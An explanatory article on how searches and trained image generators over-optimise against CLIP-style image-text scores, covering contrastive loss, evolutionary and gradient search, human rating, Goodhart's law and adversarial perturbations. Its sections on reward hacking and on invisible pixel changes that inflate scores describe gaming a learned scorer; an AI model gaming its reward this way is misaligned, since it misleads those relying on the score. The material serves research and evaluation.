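# Over-optimising images against a learned image-text score

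## The scorer, the search and the human judge

Some trained models take a picture and a sentence and return a score for how well the two match. A program can repeatedly alter a picture and keep the changes that raise this score, which often produces a picture of what the sentence describes. Past some point, though, the program may over-optimise the picture, meaning that the score keeps rising while people find that the picture matches the sentence less well. In an early case at DeepMind, Fernando, Eslami and colleagues (2021), in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders*, evolved drawings for the title "scream" and found that the score rose as the drawings came to look less like a scream.

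The scorer is a model that takes an image and a sentence, called the prompt, and returns a number, called the score. The search is the procedure that changes or selects images to raise the score. The score stands in for the judgement of people, who can look at an image and decide whether it shows what the prompt describes.

### The scorer

The best-known scorer is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), from the company OpenAI. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built it as a dual encoder, that is, a pair of neural networks trained together. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a sentence into another list of the same length (512 numbers in a widely used version, ViT-B/32). Such a list is an embedding. It helps to picture each embedding as an arrow in a space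 of 512 dimensions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two arrows:

$$s(x,y)=\frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(y)\|}$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ is the text, and $f(x)$ and $g(y)$ are their embeddings. Dividing by the lengths of the embeddings makes the score depend only on their directions. The score is 1 if the embeddings point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

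Before training, the arrow for a photograph of a dog would lie near the arrow for "a dog" only by chance, so training has to bring them together. OpenAI gathered 400 million images with their accompanying text from the web, using 500,000 search queries and taking up to 20,000 pairs for each query. Each training step computed the score of every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusted both encoders so that the true pairs scored higher and the mismatched pairs lower.

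The quantity that training reduces is the contrastive loss. Write $s_{ij}$ for the score of image $i$ with text $j$ in a batch of $N$ pairs. In the form that *DiffCLIP* (2025) uses, the loss is the average of two parts:

$$L=\tfrac12\left(-\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}\;-\;\frac1N\sum_{i}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the share of an image's own text among all the texts in the batch, and the second is the share of a text's own image among all the images. The smaller the temperature $\tau$, the more a small difference in score counts.

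A batch of three shows the arithmetic. Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, scored famous paintings against their titles with a large version of CLIP. Three of the paintings gave these scores:

| Image | "Mona Lisa" | "The Last Supper" | "The Starry Night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mona Lisa | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| The Last Supper | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
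| The Starry Night | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

This example uses $\tau=0.07$, OpenAI's starting value in training. Dividing the first row's scores by 0.07 and taking exponentials gives 96.7, 9.8 and 6.4. The true title's share is 96.7 out of 112.9, or 0.856, whose negative logarithm is 0.155. The other two rows give 0.235 and 0.350, so the rows average 0.247. The columns, worked the same way, average 0.231. The batch loss is the mean of these two averages, about 0.24. Nine equal scores would give a loss of log 3, about 1.10, and perfect separation would give 0.

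Adding 0.2 to all nine scores would not change the loss, because the same factor would appear above and below each fraction line. The loss depends only on differences within a batch, so it rewards the right ranking by a clear margin, whatever the absolute level of the scores. The temperature also changes during training, and Radford and colleagues capped the magnification at 100, which means a $\tau$ of 0.01. At that setting a lead of 0.10 gives odds of about 22,000 to one, and the loss on these three paintings drops to roughly 0.00001. It can fall almost no further, even though none of the true pairs has a score anywhere near 1.

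So CLIP learned to pick out a web image's caption from other web captions, and the reverse. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the only supervision was which image and text belong together. No person graded how well a picture fits its caption. The wrong answers in a batch were the captions and images of other web pairs. The data held no images that a program had altered to raise CLIP's score, since CLIP did not yet exist, so nothing in training directly pushed the scores of such images down.

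Radford and colleagues give a mild example of how CLIP performs on images unlike its training data. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, CLIP identified only 88% correctly, and a very simple classifier working on raw pixels did better. When they looked through the training data, they found almost no images resembling those digits. In their view, CLIP relies on its dataset being so large and varied that every image will be familiar, an assumption they call naive. The output of a search may be even less familiar than handwritten digits, because it need not resemble anything a person made for others to read.

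### What a normal score looks like

A cosine can reach 1, but CLIP normally scores a well-matched pair at about 0.3. All ten of Freiberger and colleagues' paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles and between 0.03 and 0.20 with each other's, mostly 0.1 or higher. The captioned images of the *Moonworks Lunara Aesthetic Dataset* (2026) average 0.317 on ViT-B/32, with a standard deviation of 0.025. *Modest-Align* (2025) reports an average of 30.48 for COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, but that is after dividing by the temperature. With the magnification at its cap of 100, the average cosine is about 0.30.

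Rescaling of this kind is common enough to cause confusion. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed using CLIP's score to grade image captions. They observed raw values from roughly 0 to 0.4, never negative, and multiplied them by 2.5 to spread them over the range from 0 to 1. A "CLIPScore" of 0.75 in their sense is therefore a cosine of 0.30.

Mismatched pairs score low only when the image and text have little to do with each other. In *FINEMATCH* (2024), a collection of captions with errors in particular details, the faulty captions still average between 0.3 and 0.35 with their images. Radford and colleagues found the same weakness with surveillance footage. CLIP ranked the right description of a scene first for 91.8% of images, but for only 51.1% when the list also included a nearly correct description, such as one of a car park with a red car instead of a white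 one.

There is also no fixed score above which an image counts as a match. *CLIPping the Limits* (2024), on choosing test images for automated driving, reports that the range of scores shifts with the prompt, and absolute scores from different versions of CLIP are not comparable either. This affects a search less, because it uses one prompt and one scorer throughout and only compares candidates. Normal scores still give a sense of scale. With the version of CLIP that Freiberger and colleagues used, adversarial images in which people do not see the prompt at all can reach 0.5, far above the real Mona Lisa's score with its own title.

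### The search

The search space is the set of images a search can produce, and it depends on what the search may vary. This might be the pixels themselves, the strokes of a drawing program, or the inputs or weights of an image generator. The method for finding higher-scoring images within that space is a separate choice, and many searches use one of two basic methods.

Evolution needs nothing from the scorer except the number. Fernando and colleagues started with a population of random "genotypes", each a set of numbers from which a drawing program produces strokes. The program picks two genotypes, draws both images and scores each against the prompt. It then overwrites the lower scorer with a copy of the higher one, after making small random changes to the copy. That is one tournament, and a run consists of 100,000 of them. Most random changes do harm or nothing, but a copy that happens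 to score higher wins more of its later tournaments and spreads through the population. (The scorer in most of these runs was a dual encoder trained on 1.8 billion web pairs with the same kind of loss as CLIP.)

A more efficient variant adjusts the whole design at once. Tian and Ha (2021), in *Modern Evolution Strategies for Creativity*, made pictures from 50 transparent triangles. Ten numbers describe each triangle's corners, colour and transparency, giving 500 numbers to adjust. Their method scores many slightly altered versions with CLIP, estimates which direction of change raises the score, and takes a step in that direction. About 2,000 steps were enough for each prompt.

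Evolutionary search is still used with modern generators. In *Evolutionary Optimization Trumps Adam Optimization on Embedding Space Exploration*, Pereira Neto, Correia and Machado (2025) varied the internal numerical representation of the prompt in SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator, rather than the pixels. The prompt given to the scorer stayed fixed. The search ran for 100 generations of 20 candidates, shifting each new batch towards the best candidates in the previous one. Over 36 prompts, with CLIP's score as the only target, the mean cosine similarity rose from 0.278 to 0.395.

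Gradient ascent uses the inside of the scorer as well as its output. The image encoder is a chain of smooth operations, so calculus gives the slope of the score: how much it would change if one pixel became slightly brighter, for every pixel at once. The calculation runs backwards from the score through the encoder to the image. If a generator $G$ makes the image from a list of inputs $z$, it continues back through the generator to $z$. The encoder's weights and the prompt $y$ stay fixed, and only $z$ moves, by a small step of size $\eta$ up the slope:

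$$z \leftarrow z+\eta\,\nabla_z\, s(G(z),y)$$

Then the generator makes a new image from the new $z$, and the cycle repeats. Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022) ran 400 such steps per image in *VQGAN-CLIP*. They started from random noise and minimised the angle between the two embeddings, which is equivalent to raising the cosine.

*Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (Barber, Henry and Haile, 2026), from a US Army laboratory, applies this method to load-bearing structures rather than art. The search adjusts the amount of material in each cell of a grid. It follows the slope of an objective that combines CLIP's score for a prompt such as "Eiffel tower, dark black outline" with a simulator's measure of how far the structure bends and a penalty for material. When the researchers followed the slope of CLIP's score alone, the designs showed the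 features in the prompt but included material floating in mid-air, because the score has no term for gravity.

Evolutionary search outscored gradient ascent in Pereira Neto and colleagues' comparison, even though gradient ascent can follow the slope of the score. In the same running time, evolution reached a mean of 0.395, while Adam, a standard gradient method, reached 0.333 and needed more than twice the memory. The comparison used one generator with hand-tuned settings, and both methods' scores were still rising when the runs stopped. It also had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether the higher-scoring images matched the text better.

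Best-of-n selection is simpler than either method. A generator makes n images for a prompt, the scorer ranks them, and the best one is kept. The scorer only selects among the images, so the result is always something the generator would produce anyway. *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) introduces an evolutionary method that mutates the generator's starting noise and its half-finished images. The paper uses best-of-n with CLIP's score on 200 prompts as a baseline. The evolutionary method reached higher scores for the same computation.

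A search can also train the generator, changing its weights so that its images score higher from then on. This can be done by reinforcement learning, or by calculating how the score changes with each weight and adjusting the weights to raise it. In 2025, He and colleagues ran both kinds of training, though only on a toy problem that used points in a plane instead of images and a short formula instead of a learned scorer. They list over-optimisation as a known fault of both.

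### The human judge

Human fit is how well people judge an image to match its prompt, as distinct from how attractive or realistic they find it. For the prompt "a dog", a superb photograph of a cat has low human fit, while a child's crayon drawing of a dog may have high fit. People easily blend these judgements, so the instructions to raters matter.

Human ratings are the most direct measure. Crowson and colleagues asked people to score pairs of image and prompt from 1 to 5, and told them to rate a good-looking image that misses the prompt below a worse-looking one that matches it. Over twelve prompts, images from their gradient search averaged 4.6. The best of three rival systems averaged 3.3, even though each rival image was chosen as the best of five attempts. A search can therefore raise the learned score for 400 steps and still produce images that people find very well matched to their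 prompts.

In pairwise comparisons, raters only choose which of two images matches the text better, so they don't have to agree on what a score of 3 means. He and colleagues had annotators compare videos from competing methods this way, judging text alignment separately from visual quality and motion.

A third approach hides the prompt and asks people to guess it from the image. This guards against suggestion, since a rater who has just read "scream" may see one in almost any smear of paint. The closest test in Radford and colleagues' work used photographs of pets, and five people chose among 37 breeds or answered "I don't know". They got 54% right without examples, compared with 93.5% for CLIP, and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. The photographs matched their labels, but people scored poorly because they did not know the breeds. A guessing test therefore measures how well images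 match their prompts in human eyes only when the prompts name things the guessers would recognise.

On ordinary material the score tracks such judgements well, which is why people use it as a target. Hessel and colleagues compared it with expert ratings of captions on a scale from 1 to 4 and found a rank correlation of 0.51, slightly better than earlier measures that relied on human-written captions for comparison. When one of two human-written captions described the wrong image, CLIP scored the right one higher 99% of the time. When the wrong caption differed by a single noun, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", the figure was 87%, and people manage about 92% on a similar task. When both captions were correct, CLIP gave the higher score to the one most raters preferred only 56.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. All of these tests fixed the images and varied only the captions, whereas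 a search fixes the text and keeps changing the image for as long as the score will rise.

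## When a rising score counts as over-optimisation

Early in the 100,000 tournaments of DeepMind's run for the title "scream", the drawings came to look more like a scream, and the population soon settled on a few similar designs. After that, small changes kept raising the score, but Fernando and colleagues thought the picture began to resemble its title less, and abstract shapes took over.

The evidence for this is the team's impression of a single run. They did not run a rating study, and their only explanation was that the problem "may be due to some form of pathological overfitting". After the run, they began randomly distorting each drawing before scoring it. Such an impression is reason to suspect over-optimisation, but confirming it requires measuring both the score and people's ratings of how well the images fit the text at several stages of the search.

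### Two curves

Let $t$ count the steps of a search. These may be tournaments, gradient steps or training steps, or the number of images in best-of-n. Let $S(t)$ be the score of the search's best image at step $t$, and let $H(t)$ be the average rating that a panel of people gives the same image for how well it matches the prompt. The turning point $t^*$ is the step at which $H$ is highest. The search over-optimises if it continues to a later step $t$ at which

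$$S(t)>S(t^*)\quad\text{and}\quad H(t)<H(t^*)$$

The prompt, the scorer, the panel and its instructions must stay the same. When the search trains a generator, $S$ and $H$ are averages over many prompts and images. The fall in $H$ must also exceed the noise in the ratings. If individual ratings scatter by about one point and ten people rate each image, each average is uncertain by about 0.3 of a point, so a drop of 0.2 could be noise.

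The natural measure of the damage is the drop from the highest value of $H$ to the last. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same measure for programs that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. They built small artificial worlds, such as grids of squares, and trained programs on a stand-in for the true reward. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as training optimised the stand-in more strongly. That rate depends on how they generated the worlds and rewards, so it doesn't carry over to images, but it does show that a decline is common and not inevitable.

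Comparing only the start and end of a search can miss a decline that began partway through. *Z-Reward* (2026), a paper on training image generators, reports that scores from its reward model rose and that a blind test confirmed the improvement. In the test, people compared images from the trained generator with images from the original one. This is good evidence that the training helped overall, but the fit as judged by people could still have peaked halfway through and then fallen.

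Some researchers would not count such a decline as a failure. Reward hacking is a broader term for earning a high reward without achieving what the designer wanted. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) counts optimising a stand-in as reward hacking only if the true result ends up worse than it was before the optimisation. That threshold makes sense for a search that starts from a working generator. But a drawing search starts from random strokes, which match nothing, so it could hardly end up worse. The late "scream" drawings may well have looked more like a scream than the random strokes did.

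The two thresholds can be far apart. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models, using one trained scorer as the target and a larger one in place of human judges. When they picked the best of $n$ answers by the target score, the larger scorer's ratings followed the curve $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants and $d$ measures how far the selected answers depart from the model's usual ones, with $d^2=\log n-(n-1)/n$. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Because $d$ grows so slowly with $n$, a peak at $n=100$ would put the return at about five million answers per prompt, if the curve held that far beyond the 60,000 they tested. A search could therefore make the results worse for almost its whole length and still pass the more lenient test.

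### Failures that look similar

Several other failures leave a user with a disappointing picture. For each case, the invented numbers below show what the score, human fit and attractiveness might be early, midway and late in a search. The ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Case | Score | Human fit | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-optimisation | 0.20, 0.30, 0.38 | 1.5, 4.0, 2.5 | 2.0, 3.0, 3.0 |
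| Stuck search | 0.20, 0.22, 0.22 | 1.5, 1.8, 1.8 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Scorer wrong from the start | 0.20, 0.30, 0.38 | 3.0, 2.0, 1.2 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 |
| Fit levels off | 0.20, 0.30, 0.38 | 1.5, 4.0, 4.0 | 2.0, 3.0, 3.0 |
| Beauty lost, fit kept | 0.20, 0.30, 0.38 | 1.5, 4.0, 4.0 | 2.0, 4.0, 2.0 |

A stuck search never reaches a high score. Fernando and colleagues often saw this when they let the background colour evolve. They suspected that one colour quickly took over and reduced the variety of designs, making further progress hard. A stuck search needs more searching or a better method, but more searching makes over-optimisation worse.

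A scorer may also be wrong from the start. Laidlaw and colleagues give the extreme example of a reward that is the true reward with a minus sign. Optimising it makes things worse, but nobody would have considered it a reasonable stand-in. They therefore require the stand-in to correlate with the true reward on the system's behaviour before optimisation. The same check helps with image generators that are already good, where human-rated fit may be highest at step zero and fall from there. The search has over-optimised from its first step if the score matched human ratings of the generator's original images, but if it never matched them, the scorer was a bad choice.

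Levelling off is a milder outcome, since a user who keeps the last image has wasted only computing time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the true goal plus an error. In one of their examples, the goal improves at first as selection on the measure gets stricter, then stays flat as the measure keeps rising. They call this case weak and reserve "strong" for cases in which further optimisation harms the goal, which include over-optimisation.

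Not all papers use these terms in the same way. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) uses "strong" only when the goal sinks towards its lowest possible value, so the drop from 4.0 to 2.5 in the table would count as weak. It also describes a benign case, in which the measure gradually stops predicting the goal among the highest-scoring options, yet the average value of the goal keeps rising to its maximum. So to establish over-optimisation, human ratings have to fall; it isn't enough for CLIP's score to stop predicting them among the top images of a search.

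Beauty is harder to separate from fit because much recent work on image generators treats a loss of either as the same failure. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, define reward hacking as rising scores on images that people judge to be of lower quality or to have undesirable visual patterns. *NormGuard* (2026) uses the term "reward over-optimization" for faults such as excessive sharpness and unnatural lighting. An unnaturally lit image of a dog can still match a prompt asking for a dog, so these faults count as over-optimisation in the sense used here only if they make the image match its prompt less well.

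Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP's score alone for 400 steps. The score rose by 7.27%, from 0.29 to about 0.31, and the score from a second model that they use to measure text match rose by 6.16%. Scores from two models trained to predict human preferences fell by 2.78% and 4.38%. The images seem to have become less beautiful while still matching the text, but all four numbers come from trained models, so people might have judged the match differently.

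In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the generator Janus-Pro on different rewards and found a trade-off between aesthetics and fit to the prompt. Rewards for matching the prompt lowered the measures of aesthetic quality and preference. HPS, a reward model of human preference, raised the aesthetic scores but lowered the measures of whether the images showed the right things in the right arrangement. The HPS run is the better candidate for over-optimisation because fit to the prompt declined, although again only automatic measures recorded the decline.

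*AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives an example of such a decline. The prompt described only a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball. A generator trained on HPSv3, another model of human preference, added a person to the image, which still scored highly.

When a prompt specifies a realistic image, realism is part of how well the image fits the prompt. Hong and colleagues' trained generators produced warped tennis rackets and duplicated limbs under every reward they tried. A warped racket might only slightly reduce an image's fit to "a cartoon of a tennis player", but it should reduce the fit to "a photo of a tennis player" more, since a camera would not have recorded such a racket.

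### The comparison with overfitting

Fernando and colleagues took the word "overfitting" from ordinary machine learning, where training adjusts a model's weights to do well on a training set and developers check the result on a test set not used in training. If training goes on too long, the model may keep improving on the training set while getting worse on the test set. Gao and colleagues describe this as a special case of optimising a stand-in. The training set is a finite sample that stands in for all the data of the kind on which developers want the model to do well.

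In an image search, the picture corresponds to the model, because it is what the procedure adjusts. The scorer and the prompt together correspond to the training set, and the human panel corresponds to the test set. The scorer's weights never change. A picture can become overfitted to CLIP even if CLIP itself is not overfitted to anything.

Over-optimisation differs from overfitting to a training set in a way that affects the remedy. More data from the same source dilutes the chance patterns in a training set, but a scorer's errors are fixed. The scorer gives an unchanged picture the same score every time, so scoring it again adds no information.

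In machine learning, the error on unseen data can also change direction more than once. El-Mhamdi and Hoang mention cases in which it falls, rises and then falls again as training error keeps shrinking. If human ratings of fit can recover in the same way, a turning point is reliable only for the part of a search that people have rated.

### Goodhart's law

Over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone relies on them for control. The familiar wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

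The regressional type is the simplest. If a measure equals the goal plus random noise, the options that score highest tend to be good but also to have noise in their favour. This must affect best-of-n selection with CLIP to some extent, since part of the winning image's lead will be error, but it only makes the real gain smaller than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues show that with independent, normally distributed noise the true value still rises whenever the measure rises, so this kind of noise can't produce the fall in $H$ that the definition requires. An online post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, argues that the regressional type isn't Goodhart's law at all, because the measure is no worse among the top options than it was before.

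The extremal type fits the "scream" run best. Here selection pushes the measure so high that it reaches situations unlike those in which people observed its link with the goal. One version, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, involves a learned relationship that is roughly right for familiar cases and increasingly wrong beyond them. Suppose that in web images orange stripes against green leaves nearly always mean a tiger in a jungle. A scorer can then use the colours as evidence and do well on web images. A search can supply the colours without the tiger. (DeepMind's drawings for "tiger in a jungle" did seem to concentrate on the colour of the scene and its general texture, though nobody has traced the score to those features.)

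*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of artificial agents, compares the extremal type to extrapolating a curve beyond its data points, and the regressional type to interpolating between them. Extrapolation can fail suddenly, with little warning from good results nearer the data. Gao and colleagues think the extremal type is mainly responsible for the decline they measured in language models. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training data, so a scorer may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

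The causal type partly applies. It occurs when someone intervenes on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises test scores by altering the marks. In an ordinary photograph, a screaming face produces both the features that the scorer detects and people's recognition of a scream. A search that edits pixels can add those features without the face. This resembles altering the marks, although the program changes the image rather than the scoring. Selecting the highest-scoring photographs from an existing collection would involve no such intervention. Manheim and Garrabrant class evolution as selection too, but an evolutionary search also makes new images by mutation, so the extremal and causal types are hard to separate here.

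Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with different goals. An adversarial image is usually not a case of it, because the search program that produces the image has no goals. An example would be a seller designing product pictures to fool a shop's CLIP-based search engine.

Theory gives little hope of a scorer that no search could over-optimise. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a stand-in reward unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward. They prove that, over the set of all randomised strategies, this is possible only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. Useful unhackable pairs of rewards do exist when the set of strategies is more restricted. These results concern reinforcement learning, but for images too, whether a scorer is safe to optimise depends partly on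 what the search can produce.

### Pictures that people read differently

An average rating is harder to interpret when people see different things in the same picture. If three of ten people see a scream in an abstract drawing and rate it 5, while the other seven see only paint and rate it 1, the average is 2.2. A vague drawing that everyone found a poor match could get the same average. This doesn't affect the definition, which depends only on how the average changes over time. If seven of the same ten people saw a scream in an earlier drawing, that drawing averaged 3.8, so fit has fallen.

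Two groups of viewers might also disagree about the direction of the change. Painters might find the late "scream" drawings more expressive of a scream while everyone else finds them less so. The search would then have over-optimised only by the non-painters' ratings, and a single average would hide the disagreement. Anyone claiming over-optimisation therefore has to say who rated the drawings.

Some prompts have several fair depictions. Separate DeepMind runs for "tiger in a jungle" ended in different kinds of picture. Within a single run for "cute fluffy dog with a parrot sitting next to it", some of the competing designs emphasised the dog and others the parrot. Raters should judge whether a picture is a fair depiction of the prompt, regardless of how closely it resembles an earlier favourite. If the search switches from one fair depiction to another and the ratings don't fall, it hasn't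 over-optimised, however much the picture has changed. If the parrot disappears, the ratings for fit should fall, since the prompt includes both animals.

The definition may not help much with some open-ended prompts. Fernando and colleagues also tried "Jungle in the Tiger", a phrase with no settled meaning, and got varied pictures from sixteen runs. Raters might disagree so much about what counts as a match that nobody could show that the match had got worse.

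### Whether the human eye is too narrow a standard

Using human viewers as the standard is open to objection, because DeepMind's scorer had learned from far more captioned images than anyone could look at in a lifetime. Viewers have misjudged new styles of painting before, so perhaps the late "scream" drawings did depict a scream in a way that people had not learned to recognise.

Chrisantha Fernando, who helped make the drawings and also works in oil paint and printmaking, lends this view some support. He came to feel that his "biased perspective" on good art was influencing his judgement of the machine, and thought he should have considered the machine's potential, as a good art teacher would consider a student's.

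But his remark is about good art, and human fit is about whether a picture shows what the prompt describes. Taste is also a shaky standard. Two days after describing one piece, Fernando no longer liked it and thought it was a mess, and a week later he knew how to improve it. Viewers can judge whether a drawing looks like a scream without liking it. Someone who types "scream" as a prompt is asking for what the word ordinarily means. The scorer has no independent source for that meaning, because it learned the word from text that accompanied images on the web. If a drawing scores highly for "scream" but almost no viewer can see one, the viewers are the better authority on what the prompt asked for.

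This reply is weaker for prompts such as the names of pet breeds, which need a panel of people who know the subject. It also matters little to a user who wants to be surprised. Fernando loved the pictures for "Jungle in the Tiger", which reminded him of 1950s pulp cinema posters, though they captured none of the childhood memories behind his choice of words. An artist like this may not mind if people think the pictures match the prompt less well, and can keep raising the score as long as the pictures stay interesting.

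## Why images that match nothing can outscore real matches

A search can over-optimise only if its search space contains images that outscore good matches while looking less like the prompt to people. CLIP gives high scores to a great many such images, partly because an image has so many pixels that a tiny change to each can add up to a large change in the score. Real matches also score only about 0.3, which leaves a lot of room for other images to score higher.

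### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, asked why changes too small to see could make an image classifier mislabel a picture. Their answer carries over to CLIP's score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the input size of several versions of CLIP, consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers: the red, green and blue values of every pixel, here on a scale from 0 to 1. For small changes, the score behaves roughly like a weighted sum:

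$$s(x+\delta,y)\approx s(x,y)+\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\delta_i$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th number, and $w_i$ is the slope of the score with respect to that number. If no number may change by more than $e$, the score rises most when each number with a positive slope goes up by $e$ and each with a negative slope goes down by $e$. Each number then adds $e|w_i|$ to the score, so the total rise is $e$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, which is $emn$ for $n$ numbers with an average absolute slope of $m$.

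A change of $e=2/255$ is two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and is normally invisible. With this value, $en$ is about 1,181, so an average slope of only 0.000085 is enough to raise the score by 0.1, which is more than half the difference between a painting's score with its own title and its score with another painting's title. At the same slope, changing a single number by 2/255 would move the score by less than a millionth.

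Random noise of the same size barely changes the score, because its upward and downward effects mostly cancel. If all the slopes had the same size, random changes of ±2/255 would typically move the score by $em\sqrt n$, or about 0.0003, which is nearly 400 times less than the chosen changes move it. So a scorer can cope well with ordinary camera noise and still be easy for a search to mislead. Goodfellow and colleagues saw the same thing in two handwritten-digit classifiers that they had trained on randomly noisy digits. The classifiers still misread 86% and 90% of digits altered by following the slopes.

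None of this requires a deep network. In another test, a simple linear classifier told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Changing every pixel by a quarter of the full brightness range, in the direction given by the classifier's weights, raised the error rate to 99%. People could still read the digits, and the pattern of changes didn't look related to a 3 or a 7.

In *FuseDream*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021) tried the one-step method on CLIP. They took a photograph, computed the slope of its score for a text, and changed the pixels slightly in the direction that raised the score. The new image looked almost identical to the photograph but scored much higher. How well people would say it fit the text must have stayed about the same, so nearly all of the rise was error. This single example shows that such images exist, but not how common they are.

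Later tests suggest that they are very common. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, used CLIP's image embeddings to decide which of two pictures was more similar to a third. A ViT-B/32 version agreed with people 85.1% of the time. When the researchers altered the third picture by at most 4/255 per value, using 100 steps of a gradient method to find the most damaging changes, agreement fell to 0.0%. The test involved no text, so the weakness must lie in the image encoder.

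The score can change sharply even without a search. Zhang and Wan (2025), in *Re-Thinking the Automatic Evaluation of Image-Text Alignment in Text-to-Image Models*, generated 1,000 images and added 1 to every pixel value below 255, an invisible brightening. The images' CLIP scores averaged about 26, equivalent to a cosine of 0.26. The brightening moved the score by 0.74 on average and by 7.30 in the worst case, a cosine shift of 0.073. If the score is linear over so small a step, the worst-case image must have an average slope of at least 0.00012, assuming 150,528 inputs. That is steeper than the 0.000085 in the example above, although most images' scores moved far less.

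The weighted sum is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the changes get larger. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined classifiers along straight lines leading away from an image and found that their output was less linear in the direction of the one-step method than in random directions. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' stronger claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. It weakens the weighted-sum argument less, because a search can take a small step, recompute the slopes and repeat.

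### Why real matches stop near 0.3

Real matches get a CLIP score of only about 0.3, well below the maximum of 1, which leaves room for an adversarial image to outscore them. These scores are low because of where CLIP places its embeddings. When scaled to length 1, the embeddings all lie on a sphere, with images in one region and texts in another. Researchers call the space between these regions the modality gap. Two points with a cosine of $s$ are $\sqrt{2-2s}$ apart, so a matched pair with a score of 0.3 is 1.18 apart, on a sphere with a diameter of only 2.

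Training leaves this gap even though its purpose is to bring matching images and texts together. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) explains why, using proofs and small simulations. Before training, the random networks put all the images in one tight cluster and all the texts in another. The contrastive loss then pulls each text towards its own image and pushes it away from the other images. The push is stronger for texts on the side of their cluster nearest the images, and the pull is stronger for texts on the far side. The text cluster therefore flattens along the line between the two clusters, and so does the image cluster.

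Once the image and text clusters are both flat, the pull between matching pairs and the push between mismatched pairs cancel along the line between the clusters. Training keeps arranging the points within each cluster until every text lies opposite its own image, but the distance between the clusters stays the same. By then the loss is close to zero. Closing the gap would raise all the scores in a batch by the same amount, which would leave the loss unchanged.

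The proofs assume that the clusters start out tight and well separated, and that the pushes and pulls later balance. Chowers and colleagues measured the starting clusters in CLIP and found them as assumed, but their evidence for the balance comes from a small simulation. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists several other explanations, including insufficient training and an imbalance of information between images and captions. For a search, the cause matters less than the fact that ordinary images all lie some distance from the text they match.

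A search isn't limited to natural images. Freiberger and colleagues, whose scores for famous paintings appeared earlier, reasoned that if natural images can get only so close to a text, some unnatural image might get closer. It might even be closer to each of several texts than the right picture for that text.

The gap between image and text embeddings can't explain adversarial images on its own. Croce and colleagues started from a plain grey image and raised its similarity to the embedding of a real picture. The target was itself an image embedding, so there was no gap to cross, and the original picture would match it with a cosine of exactly 1. With ordinary CLIP, the search still produced only noise. The gap helps explain why an adversarial image can outscore a real match, but the encoder has a separate fault, which is that it can give noise the embedding of a meaningful picture.

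Scorers that don't compare separate image and text embeddings have a related problem. VQAScore gives a model the image with a question about whether it shows the text, and uses the probability of the answer "yes" as the score. In Zhang and Wan's test, its scores changed less than CLIP's on average, relative to their wider range. Yet the invisible brightening moved its score for "A sculpture of a green hot rod on a city sidewalk" from 43.85 to 33.49. This shows that the scorer is unstable, but not how high a search could push its score, because the test didn't search for increases.

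### One image for ten paintings

To test their idea, Freiberger and colleagues looked for a single image that would match ten prompts, each giving the title and artist of a famous artwork. They defined the image's quality as the lowest of its ten scores, so a search could not succeed by matching one prompt very well and neglecting the rest.

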